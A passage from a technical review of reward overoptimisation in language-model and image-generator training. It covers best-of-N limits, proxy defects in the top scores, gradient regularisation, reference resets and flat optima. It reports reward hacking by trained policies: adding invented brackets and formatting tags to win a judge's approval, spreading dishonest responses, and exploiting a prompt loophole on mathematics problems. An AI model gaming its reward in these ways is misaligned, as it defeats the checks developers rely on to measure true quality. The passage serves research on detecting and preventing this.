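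Squashing leaves a method unaffected only if the method uses just the order of the scores. Scattering also leaves the average true reward of the KL-penalised optimum unchanged, but squashing generally changes it, because the weights $e^{U/\beta}$ depend on the size of the scores. The same is true of soft best-of-N, which picks among the N candidates with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda U}$. Khalaf and colleagues remove the effect of squashing by converting scores to quantiles before tuning λ.

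### When best-of-N can decline

Gui and colleagues also work out what one more sample is worth. An extra response changes the result only if it beats the current winner. The chance that the current winner is below quantile u and the new response above it is $u^N(1-u)$. Adding up the changes in Q that the new response jumps across gives

$$V_{N+1}-V_N=\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

Because the weight $u^N(1-u)$ is never negative, an extra sample can lower the average true reward only if Q falls somewhere. If Q is falling at its upper end, the average must eventually decline as N grows. A dip at lower quantiles may have no visible effect, because gains at higher quantiles can outweigh it. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of $V_N$ against N never has more turning points than Q.

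The position of a turn determines which values of N it affects most. The weight is greatest at u = N/(N + 1), so a turn at the 75th percentile matters most when N is about 3, and a turn at the 99th percentile matters most when N is about 99.

Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim in their Theorem 1, that $V_N$ has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. It could then only rise throughout, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall throughout. The claim holds if Q has at most one turning point, but not in general. The proof mistakenly applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with N.

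The glitchy proxy described earlier, which adds 5 points to one response in ten regardless of quality, is a counterexample. Sorted by score, the bottom 45% of responses are wrong, the next 45% are right, the next 5% are wrong and the top 5% are right. Accuracy is

$$V_N=0.9^N-0.45^N+1-0.95^N,$$

which peaks at N = 4, bottoms out at N = 13 and passes its earlier peak at N = 26.

The mistake can lead a developer to choose a bad N. HedgeTune, the tuning method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the N at which the slope of $V_N$ is zero. Here there are two such points, and the one near 13 is a local minimum. A developer who stopped increasing N at the first decline would get 80%, while a hundred samples give 99%.

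Averaging over prompts can also produce a curve with several turning points. Gui and colleagues point out that if Q peaks at a low quantile for easy prompts and a high one for hard prompts, the average curve may rise and fall twice even though each prompt's curve has a single peak.

### Defects in the top one per cent

Suppose two proxies have the same Q except in the top fraction d of scores. Best-of-N results can then differ only when the winner comes from that fraction, so Gui and colleagues bound the difference by

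$$\big(V_{\max}-V_{\min}\big)\big(1-(1-d)^N\big),$$

which is at most Nd times the range of V. For d = 0.01 and N = 64, the chance that the winner comes from the top 1% is $1-0.99^{64}$, or 47%. A defect confined to one response in a hundred can therefore ruin almost half of all best-of-64 results.

For example, suppose answers are right or wrong and an answer's chance of being right equals its score quantile, so Q(u) = u. A second proxy ranks answers the same way, except that its top 1% are always wrong.

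| N | Winner from the top 1% | Accuracy, sound proxy | Accuracy, defective proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 49% |
| 10 | 10% | 91% | 81% |
| 64 | 47% | 98% | 51% |
| 256 | 92% | 99.6% | 8% |

A conventional benchmark that tests how often the proxy prefers the better of two random responses would hardly reveal the defect, because only about 2% of its pairs include a response from the top 1%.

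Gui and colleagues describe such a defect as invisible until N is around 1/d, which is 100 here. That is a good guide to when most of the damage appears, but accuracy can start to decline much sooner. With the defective proxy, accuracy peaks at N = 9 or 10, which is about $1/\sqrt d$ in this example. By then the sound part of the ranking can add little more accuracy, so even a small risk of landing in the top 1% outweighs the gain from another sample.

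The limit also applies to audits. If an auditor samples 32 responses per prompt, the highest-scoring one represents roughly the top 3%, so the auditor learns almost nothing about the top 0.1%.

Clipping the scores can help where squashing can't, because clipping creates ties. If a developer caps the defective proxy's scores at the 90th percentile and chooses at random among tied responses, accuracy levels off at about 85%, because only a tenth of the tied responses come from the bad 1%. Without a cap, the best choice of N gives 81% accuracy.

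Khalaf and colleagues built a defect of this kind into a test. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy reward, except in a top band where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. With the defect confined to the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. At that N, 92% of ordinary best-of-N winners come from the defective band. Because they chose the defect themselves, the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how often such defects occur.

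They also trained small proxies on preferences from a separate gold model. Some runs showed the familiar rise and fall. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, it was best not to select at all.

### How much can best-of-N lose?

Even with a well-tuned N, best-of-N isn't always a good method. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare it with the best any method could do using the same proxy and base policy. They assume the true reward lies between 0 and R, and measure the proxy's error as its root-mean-square error ε over the base policy's responses.

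Their benchmark is some better policy π\*. How hard it is to match depends on its coverage,

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

which is small if the base policy already produces the better policy's responses fairly often. Once N is large enough relative to C, the true reward of best-of-N falls short of that of π\* by at most a constant times

$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N.$$

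The first term reflects the risk that the sample contains no response good enough to match π\*, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from overoptimisation. Its growth follows from the winner's density, $Nu^{N-1}$, whose mean square is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about N/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the winner's average absolute error is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/2}$.

The damage comes close to this limit when the errors are at the very top of the ranking. Suppose a proxy is perfect except for one response in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the top score, with an error of 1. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but at N = 10,000, best-of-N returns a worthless response 63% of the time.

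Huang and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, such losses are unavoidable in some cases. They also show that for every N there is a case in which best-of-N falls short by about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, even though C stays small. The best possible method would fall short by only about $\varepsilon\sqrt C$. If ε is 0.001 and C is close to 1, the shortfall is roughly 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the best possible method, ignoring constants. The gap arises because best-of-N needs a large N to find good responses but a small N to avoid exploiting errors.

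Best-of-N does achieve the optimal dependence on ε under the stricter condition that no response is many times more probable under π\* than under the base policy. Tasks with right and wrong answers often meet this condition. If the base policy is right half the time, a policy that gives only its right answers makes each of them twice as probable.

Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism to close the gap in other cases. It samples responses with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\max(0,U(y)-\lambda)$, where λ depends on a separately chosen degree of caution. More samples only bring its output distribution closer to this one, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

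Best-of-N and the cautious method were each tested with 8,192 samples per problem. On grade-school mathematics, with Mistral-7B as the base model and a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N was 12% less accurate than the base model alone, in relative terms, while the cautious method was 4% more accurate. With the largest reward model tested, best-of-N gained 64% and the cautious method 53%. These results use the best-performing degree of caution for each comparison, which favours the cautious method. Caution therefore seems most useful when the proxy is poor, and it can reduce the gain from a good one.

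These bounds depend on the scale of the scores, through ε, but not on which responses are neighbours. An increasing rescaling of the proxy does not change which response best-of-N picks, so the bound on best-of-N's losses holds for whichever such rescaling gives the smallest ε. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest way to measure a proxy's faults.

### Where neighbours matter again

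The scattering argument does not account for how the base policy was trained. Huang and colleagues note that it may already have been trained on human preferences. If that training used a rugged reward, ruggedness may have helped determine which responses the base policy now produces. Some developers also train a model on its own best-of-N winners and then repeat the process. The network generalises from each winner to similar responses, so those responses also affect the next round.

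This objection is sound, but it concerns how the base policy was produced. Once training stops, Q again determines what best-of-N will do. The developer still has to measure Q separately for each base policy, since Gui and colleagues found that a single reward model could be well calibrated in the tail on one model's programs and poorly calibrated on another's.

A more direct exception is any search that builds on its own results. An evolutionary search keeps the highest-scoring responses, makes small changes to them and scores the new versions. A tree search extends the partial responses that look most promising. Both concentrate their sampling near earlier winners, so the identity no longer applies. Scattering would change the outcome, because a small change to a winner would be no more likely to score well than a jump to a random place on the map.

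A smooth proxy can be more dangerous than a rugged one for such searches, because it lets them climb step by step to scores that best-of-N might need millions of samples to reach. If Q starts to fall only at those scores, the smooth proxy leads to overoptimisation, whereas ruggedness would have stopped the search earlier.

Rugged error can still mislead a search that chooses between close neighbours. In the earlier example of a rippled proxy, two points half a wave apart differ by 0.016 in true reward but by as much as 0.1 in error, so choosing between them mostly selects for error. On its own, this tends to stall a search, as it did the climber in that example. The true reward falls a long way only if the errors also favour worse responses, step after step. According to Huang and colleagues, most tree-search methods do not account for errors in the score.

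## Does ruggedness matter when training follows gradients?

Ruggedness can matter when training follows gradients, because each update depends on how the reward varies among similar outputs. Randomly rearranging which outputs are near each other leaves best-of-N unchanged, but it would change where such training goes. In several experiments from 2026, steering training away from areas where the reward changes steeply raised the true reward, though in one test the benefit disappeared with longer training. The evidence that steepness caused the earlier losses is weaker.

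### How similar outputs affect an update

Developers of image generators often differentiate the reward itself. An image reward model U is a differentiable function of the pixels, so its gradient ∇U shows how to change each pixel to raise the score. Training then adjusts the generator's weights to produce that change. The slope of U at the current image determines the update, so a jagged proxy can push the update in the wrong direction.

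Text has no such slope. Policy-gradient training uses only the scores of sampled responses, and similar responses affect each other through the network, because a weight change that makes one response more probable usually makes others like it more probable too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work this out for a simplified policy. Each response y has a fixed feature vector φ(y), and its probability is proportional to $e^{\phi(y)\cdot\theta}$, where θ stands for the weights. With exact gradients and very small steps, the exponent changes at the rate

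$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\phi(y)\cdot\theta=\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(U(z)-J\big)\,\phi(z)\cdot\phi(y),$$

where J is the policy's average proxy reward. Response y therefore gains from every above-average response whose features resemble its own. If all the feature vectors were perpendicular and of equal length, only y's own term would remain, and scattering the outputs would make no difference. The similarity that matters is similarity in the network's features, which may have little to do with how many words two responses share.

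Sampling also averages out fine irregularities. Take the earlier proxy U(x) = x + 0.05 sin(200x), with its 33 peaks, and a policy whose outputs are normally distributed around a mean μ with standard deviation s. Away from the ends of the interval, the average score is

$$J(\mu)=\mu+0.05\,e^{-20000s^2}\sin(200\mu).$$

With s = 0.015, about half a wavelength, the slope of J stays between 0.89 and 1.11, so training climbs steadily past every ripple. With s = 0.005, the slope ranges from −5 to 7, and training can get stuck. Training usually narrows a policy, so ripples that the policy averages out at first may matter later.

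### Reaching outputs that sampling would miss

Gradients can find outputs that random sampling would almost never produce. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers. A small step along the gradient raises the score by the step length times the gradient norm, whereas a random step of the same length typically changes it by about 1/887 as much (887 is the square root of 786,432). The chance that a random step raises the score by even a tenth as much as the gradient step is below one in $10^{1700}$. If the proxy is wrong in the gradient direction, even a very large sample of the base policy's best-scoring images would not reveal the error.

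Image classifiers have the same weakness. An attacker can follow the gradient to an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged but gets a different label. Kim and Sim regard reward hacking in image generators as the same phenomenon, with a reward model in place of the classifier. Training a classifier on adversarial examples makes it more robust, but Kim and Sim consider this impractical for reward models because it would take a larger model and more labelled data.

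Some evidence links robustness to flatness. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) compared classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images. Classifiers with lower loss on adversarial images tended to be in regions of weight space where that loss was flatter. Methods designed to find flat regions also improved robustness. This supports the analogy, but a classifier's error on adversarial images differs from the quality of a generator's output.

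Language models reach rare outputs less directly. In the formula above, a response's effect on its own probability is multiplied by that probability, so a very rare response barely influences training. Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy is wrong only on a set of responses that is rare enough under the base policy, training on the proxy and training on the true reward give nearly the same policy for some time. To keep the two policies within a distance ε up to time T, the set's total probability must be at most

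$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}},$$

where Δ is the largest error and B the length of the longest feature vector. With B and Δ equal to 1 and ε = 0.01, this limit is about one in a million at T = 1 but two in $10^{15}$ at T = 3.

The theorem therefore gives a much stronger guarantee for short training runs than for long ones. It also concerns the total probability of all wrongly scored responses, and a flaw that can appear in countless forms may be fairly common even if each form is very rare. Kwa and colleagues' policy ended up filling its responses with the word "the", which shows how far gradual training can move a policy from ordinary text.

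### From a flat optimum to an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues argue in three steps that the proxy is more accurate for a policy at a flat optimum. They measure accuracy by the preference loss, the average of −log q over pairs of responses from the current policy, where q is the probability that the proxy gives to the observed preference.

They begin by penalising how steeply the average proxy reward J changes with the policy's weights. They maximise $J-\gamma\|\nabla J\|^2$, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Earlier work on supervised learning found that such a penalty, called gradient regularisation, favours flat optima. They call an optimum flat if no weight change within a given radius lowers J by more than a small amount h.

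Next, they connect the weights to the outputs. They assume that outputs are continuous and that the policy adds normally distributed noise Z, with a fixed spread, to a mean output. Changing the weights then shifts the mean by some distance D, so flatness in the weights implies flatness around the mean output. They also assume that the slope of the proxy changes by at most κ per unit of distance. The slope at the mean output is then at most

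$$G=\frac hD+\frac{\kappa D}{2}+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|.$$

Two outputs form a sharp pair if they lie within δ of each other but their scores differ by more than K. If K/δ exceeds G, at least one output in any sharp pair must lie further than (K/δ − G)/κ from the mean. A flatter optimum lowers G, which enlarges the region around the mean that cannot contain a sharp pair and reduces the upper bound on the share of sharp pairs.

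Finally, they assume that the slope of the true reward V is at most L. Outputs within δ of each other can then differ by at most Lδ in true reward, so if K is greater than Lδ, the proxy must exaggerate the difference in every sharp pair. If p is the probability that a pair drawn from the policy is sharp, the proxy's preference loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,p,$$

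where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$.

For example, with K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, the factor in front of p is 0.13. If 5% of pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.007, whereas guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69. So the minimum harm from a modest number of sharp pairs is small, although the actual harm could be much larger.

This last result shows that sharp pairs make a proxy inaccurate, but removing them doesn't necessarily make it accurate, because a smooth proxy can also rank responses wrongly.

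The second step can also be uninformative for the proxies that seem most dangerous. The slope of the rippled proxy above changes by up to 2,000 per unit of distance, so κ = 2,000. If the policy's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the last term of G alone is about 16. This proxy's steepest slope is 11, so the theorem rules out only pairs that could never occur.

The first step also has a gap. The gradient of J is zero at every exact maximum, so the penalty doesn't distinguish sharp maxima from flat ones once training has settled. It can only affect which maximum training reaches, or how training behaves while noise keeps the policy moving.

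Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumptions fit text poorly because a language model chooses among discrete words. They suggest measuring distance in the model's internal representations instead, so that responses with similar meanings are close. They accept that on reasoning tasks the true reward may change abruptly between a right answer and nearby responses, which would break the third assumption. They therefore rely on experiments to show that the method works for language models.

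### Resetting the reference policy

Their first experiments use reference resets, a method from earlier work. Training has an ordinary KL penalty, with the base policy as the initial reference, but every few hundred steps the current policy becomes the new reference. If each round reaches its exact optimum, it multiplies every response's probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, so k rounds multiply it by $e^{kU/\beta}$. In theory, this is equivalent to training once with a penalty weight of β/k.

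The results differed in practice when Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with a gold reward model supplying the true reward. For a 1-billion-parameter model, no fixed penalty weight matched reference resets. With resets, 78.1% of its summaries scored higher than the reference summary under the gold model, compared with 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty. Resets also did better by 16.1 and 7.9 percentage points for two of the other three models, and worse by 0.5 points for the third. In one comparison, both methods reached a similar proxy reward after 1,200 steps, but resets gave a much higher gold score.

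The two methods have the same base policy, the same rewards and, in theory, the same optimum, so the difference must come from the path of training. The joint distribution of U and V under the base policy doesn't describe that path. This is good evidence that training dynamics matter, but not that flatness is the reason.

Ackermann and colleagues gathered direct evidence by tracking the gradient norm, sharpness and preference loss during a run with resets. They estimated sharpness by perturbing the weights in 32 random ways and recording the largest drop in proxy reward. The gradient norm jumped after each reset while the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and preference loss all fell.

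They concluded that the resets improve accuracy by leading training to flatter regions. They also tried weakening the penalty on a schedule that should have had the same optimum in each round. This worked better than a fixed penalty but not as well as resets. They explain the remaining gap by arguing that resets keep the policy close to a good region it has already found. That explanation would apply even if the region were steep.

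### Penalising the gradient directly

Resets need many training steps, so Ackermann and colleagues also applied gradient regularisation directly. Their code treats training as minimising a loss, the negative of the reward objective. It calculates the gradient $g_1$ at the current weights, moves the weights a small distance $\epsilon g_1$ to where the loss is higher, and calculates a second gradient $g_2$ there using the same responses. The update then follows

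$$g_1+\frac{\gamma}{\epsilon}(g_2-g_1).$$

In the mathematics experiments, γ and ϵ were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to $g_2$. This is close to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a popular method that also takes the gradient at a deliberately worsened set of weights. Gradient regularisation adds little to the training time. On eight processors, generating the responses for one update took 7.4 seconds, while the update itself took 0.15 seconds with gradient regularisation and 0.06 seconds without it.

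The first three rows of the table below show how often the trained policy beat a reference response on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano judged these comparisons and also supplied the preferences for training the reward model. The other rows show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program supplied the correctness reward in two of these rows, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model acted as judge in the last two. All figures are percentages.

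| Task and policy size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, program, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, program, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
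| GSM8K, judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The last row is the clearest case of overoptimisation. Without regularisation, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, even though the judge had access to the correct answer. In similar runs, the smaller policy learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient norm rose as this began.

Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty in every row, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. On AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early based on its win rate, so these figures show how high the true reward got rather than whether it later fell. They repeated the 1.5B experiment twice, starting from the initial fine-tuning. Across the three versions, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points, while the KL penalty's win rate varied from 25.1%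 to 38.5%. Reference resets did best in the version with the most accurate reward model.

They tried only two KL weights at 3B and did not tune the KL weight on GSM8K, so the 12-point gap in the last row might shrink with a better KL weight. They did not tune the strength of gradient regularisation on GSM8K either, but they tried two learning rates with gradient regularisation.

They tested their theory more directly by varying the strength of gradient regularisation on the summarisation task. Stronger regularisation gave a lower preference loss on the current policy's responses, and with strong regularisation the loss fell below its starting value. They did not see this with a KL penalty or with resets. Because they changed the strength deliberately, this is better evidence than a correlation between two quantities in a single run.

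Preference loss uses only differences between scores, so it can still miss an important kind of error, one shared by both responses in a pair. If a policy adds the same flattering sentence to every response and the proxy overrates each one by three points, the errors cancel in every pair and the loss is no higher, even if readers dislike all the responses.

### Sharp rewards in image generators

The argument about steepness applies more naturally to image generation, where training follows the slope of the reward. *NormGuard* (2026) lists easily visible signs of overoptimisation in generators, including over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting.

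Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, to score well on HPSv2, a reward model trained on human choices between images. During training, they measured the sharpness of the reward around the generated images, using the average drop defined earlier. They could not collect human judgements of every image, so they used two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, in place of the true reward. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward.

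To address this, they train on a flattened reward, the lowest score within a small radius of the image. Flattening lowers the score of an image on a narrow peak, because its neighbours score badly, but barely changes the score of an image on a broad plateau. They estimate the flattened reward with the same single step they use to measure sharpness, and train on the gradient at the point that step reaches. They do the same with the generator's weights.

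Flattening made the biggest difference to AlignProp, one of four fine-tuning methods they tested:

| Generator | HPSv2.1 (proxy) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

AlignProp alone raised the proxy but lowered PickScore, which suggests mild overoptimisation. Flattening reversed the fall in PickScore and raised the proxy far more than AlignProp alone had. If flattening had only stopped the generator from exploiting the proxy, the proxy score should have risen less. Flattening seems to have improved the optimisation as a whole, so the improvement in PickScore can't all be due to less exploitation.

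The other three methods gained less on the same prompts, and their PickScore rose by 0.01 to 0.24. Kim and Sim report that flattening the image space and flattening the weight space each help separately, but with DRTune, one of the three methods, using either alone lowered PickScore slightly, from 21.91 to 21.83. They also showed images to 17 people and report that the results supported their method, but warn that the study was too small to be conclusive.

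### Smoothing in offline design

The same problem occurs in offline model-based optimisation, where engineers search for a better design, such as a new molecule, using only a fixed set of past measurements. They fit a surrogate model to the measurements and follow its gradient to improve the design. They can't test new designs along the way, so they can't correct the surrogate's errors.

*RoMA* (2021) warns that simple gradient ascent easily finds adversarial examples, which are designs that the surrogate scores very differently from the true objective. It trains the surrogate to be smooth by adding random noise to the inputs while perturbing the surrogate's weights in the worst direction. Kim and Sim later did something similar with images, but they left the reward model unchanged and smoothed the signal taken from it.

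*Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a small random perturbation of the surrogate changes its expected output by more than a set threshold, and trains the surrogate to keep this probability low. A surrogate can have low sensitivity and still be wrong if every slightly perturbed version makes the same mistake.

The alternative is to restrict the search. Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, keep the search in regions where the surrogate is reliable, and adjust the strength of this restriction during the search. Their method plays much the same role as a KL penalty. They report that it outperformed existing methods on a range of design tasks when combined with a standard search algorithm. A search can also avoid bad designs by staying close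 to known ones, so success with smoothing doesn't show that roughness was the only problem.

### Does flatness cause the improvement?

The correlations Kim and Sim report come from checkpoints of a single training run. Any two quantities that drift in opposite directions during a run will have a strong negative correlation, even if neither affects the other. Sharpness could rise because the images are moving away from those the reward model was trained on, while quality falls for another reason. Comparing several reward models after the same amount of optimisation would remove this shared trend.

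They also measured sharpness with a single step because this gave the strongest correlation with quality. Choosing a measure this way tends to exaggerate the correlation. The single step's stronger correlation is also a little awkward for their theory, because several steps should come closer to the true worst point.

PickScore and ImageReward are also imperfect reward models. As Kim and Sim acknowledge, using them makes sense only if their weaknesses differ from the proxy's. If all three models give high scores to the same artificial look, a generator could exploit it without its PickScore or ImageReward scores falling.

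A simple time trend is less of a problem for Ackermann and colleagues because repeated resets make the gradient norm and preference loss rise and fall several times. But all their measurements could still depend on the time since the last reset. Just after a reset, the policy changes quickly and produces unfamiliar responses, which could raise both the gradient norm and the loss.

The gradient norm can also rise for a reason unrelated to sharp differences between similar responses. Suppose a policy gives a dishonest response with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and an honest one otherwise, and the proxy scores the dishonest response 1 and the honest one 0. The expected proxy score $J$ is then $p$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, which increases as $p$ rises from 0 to 1/2.

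| Share of dishonest responses | Slope |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

The slope rises as the dishonest response becomes more common, then falls once that response has taken over. This holds whether or not the two responses are similar. A rising gradient norm can therefore be a useful warning sign even if ruggedness plays no part in the problem. But a team that checks only after the hack has taken over will find the objective flat and may wrongly conclude that training is going well.

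In this example, a weak penalty on the slope slows the spread of the dishonest response through the middle of the range but does not reverse it afterwards. A strong enough penalty would stop the spread early.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found a similar delay in a preliminary study. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let it earn the reward without solving them. They then measured the true reward on problems without the loophole.

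| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions (rank 5) | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Gradient regularisation and SAM preserved much of the true reward after one pass, but none after two. Deng and colleagues' own method, in the last row, first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which its weights change. During reinforcement learning, it allows only updates in those directions. The comparison favours their method because the clean examples give it information about the intended task that the other methods lack.

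The loophole may be a flat but wrong maximum. If it works on almost every problem and however the model words its response, small changes to the response won't lower the reward. Deng and colleagues did not measure its sharpness, so this is only a plausible explanation. Ackermann and colleagues had warned that if a proxy has flat but wrong maxima, gradient regularisation could even cause reward hacking, and the gradient norm could be misleading. They did not observe this in their experiments and knew of no proxies with such maxima.

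Slower training does not explain all the benefits of regularisation, however. In the three AlpacaFarm experiments at 1.5B parameters, gradient regularisation used a higher learning rate and reached its early-stopping point in 8.5 to 22 minutes, sooner than the KL penalty each time. The image results are mixed. With one fine-tuning method, flattening reduced the distance from the original generator's images, on a standard measure, from 76 to 49. With DRTune, it increased the distance from 89 to 93, but preference scores still improved.

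Gradient regularisation also helps when the proxy has little error to exploit. On MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6% even though a program checked the answers. Without regularisation, accuracy on the hardest fifth of problems peaked early and then slipped, while accuracy on the easiest held steady. Ackermann and colleagues call this focus on easy questions a form of reward hacking, but it could equally be a failure to learn difficult skills from a mostly accurate reward.

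*Flat-RLVR* (2026) uses sharpness-aware updates for this broader purpose. It applies them every few steps when training language models on automatically checked mathematics problems, and measures whether at least one of up to 256 attempts is correct. If flatter training generally helps models learn, some of its advantage with learned reward models will be unrelated to proxy error.

One detail of the implementation also fits poorly with the proposed mechanism. Under the theory, the second gradient should be calculated from new responses, but reusing the old ones gave a best win rate of 58.4%, against 53.0% for new ones. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the extra noise from sampling again. Each setting had only one run, so the difference may also be due to chance.

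### When a flat objective slows training

A flat objective can also mean that there is too little signal to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, meaning how much the scores of a policy's responses to the same prompt differ. The policy gradient without a KL penalty satisfies

$$\|\nabla J\|\le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(U)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\log\pi(y)\|^2},$$

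by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the proxy gives nearly the same score to every likely response, the gradient is small, even if the proxy ranks all the responses correctly.

When the variance $\mathrm{Var}(U)$ is small, the gradient starts small, and Razin and colleagues prove that it can't then grow quickly enough to make training fast. With other factors fixed, the time needed to raise the average reward by a set amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}(U)^{-1/3}$, so making the variance a thousand times smaller raises this minimum tenfold. This bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

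In one experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained with different rewards, using a strong reward model as the true reward. One proxy ranked every pair correctly but squeezed the scores together, which reduced the variance of its rewards to 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the less accurate proxies. Training on this perfectly accurate proxy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one imperfect proxy worked better than training on the true reward itself.

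Across the six reward models compared, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. A score combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Six models are too few for precise estimates, and one was deliberately built to be accurate but have low reward variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not be typical.

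The squeezed proxy would cause no trouble for best-of-N, since it leaves the order of the responses unchanged. It would look safe by most measures of steepness, but because its scores are close together, not because it agrees better with the true reward. A team comparing the gradient norms of two reward models therefore has to put the models on the same scale first, as Razin and colleagues did.

High variance is risky because it speeds up learning even when the proxy is inaccurate. In longer runs, true reward stopped rising sooner when training used a proxy than when it used the true reward itself, and could then fall. In tests of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

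Shang and colleagues show that making the proxy less accurate for certain responses can even help. Suppose a policy gives bad responses (V = 0) 60% of the time, mediocre ones (V = 0.5) 39% of the time and excellent ones (V = 1) 1% of the time, and each kind has its own weight. The average reward is 0.205. By the formula for the simplified policy, the weight for mediocre responses initially grows at a rate of 0.39 × 0.295, or 0.115, and the weight for excellent ones at 0.01 × 0.795, or 0.008. Training on the true reward therefore first shifts the policy towards mediocre responses.

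If the proxy wrongly scores mediocre responses 0, the average falls to 0.01. The weight for mediocre responses then shrinks slightly, while the weight for excellent ones grows at 0.0099. Shang and colleagues prove that the pull towards mediocre responses can delay training for an arbitrarily long time, so this error can make training much shorter. If the mediocre responses lie between the bad and the excellent ones, the error puts a dip in an otherwise smooth slope. Smoothing out the dip would make the proxy more accurate but slow training down.

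## How do the errors of real reward models behave at high scores?

In most tests, the responses that a reward model scores highest are better than average, and the scores show little sign of a heavy tail. The clearest failures are in code generation, where several reward models gave their highest scores to programs that were wrong more often than average. Some researchers have studied only the distribution of scores, which needs no labels, but checking the top-scoring responses against true quality has been far more informative.

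### How to estimate a tail

A quantile–quantile (Q-Q) plot compares a sample with a reference distribution by plotting each score against the value at the same rank in the reference distribution. A straight line means the two have the same shape, and an upward bend at the right-hand end means the sample has the thicker upper tail. The exponential distribution is the natural reference here because it marks the boundary between heavy and light tails. The points curve upwards if the sample has a heavy tail and downwards if it has the tail of a normal distribution.

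The Hill estimator gives a number instead. It assumes that the tail follows a power law, with P(U > u) proportional to $u^{-\nu}$. Among scores above a threshold, the logarithm of the score divided by the threshold then averages 1/ν. The estimator takes this average over the k highest scores:

$$\hat\xi=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{U_{(i)}}{U_{(k+1)}},$$

where $U_{(1)}$ is the highest score, $U_{(2)}$ the next, and so on. If the tail really is a power law, the estimate settles near 1/ν as the researcher varies k. Otherwise it keeps drifting, sometimes so slowly that the drift is hard to see. For a large sample from a standard normal distribution, it is about 0.21 over the top 5% of scores, 0.13 over the top 1% and 0.08 over the top 0.1%. Someone who looked at only one of these figures could mistake the normal tail for a power law with an exponent somewhere between 5 and 12.

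The estimate also depends on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score lowers the estimate for the top 1% from 0.13 to 0.03.

### What a sample can't show

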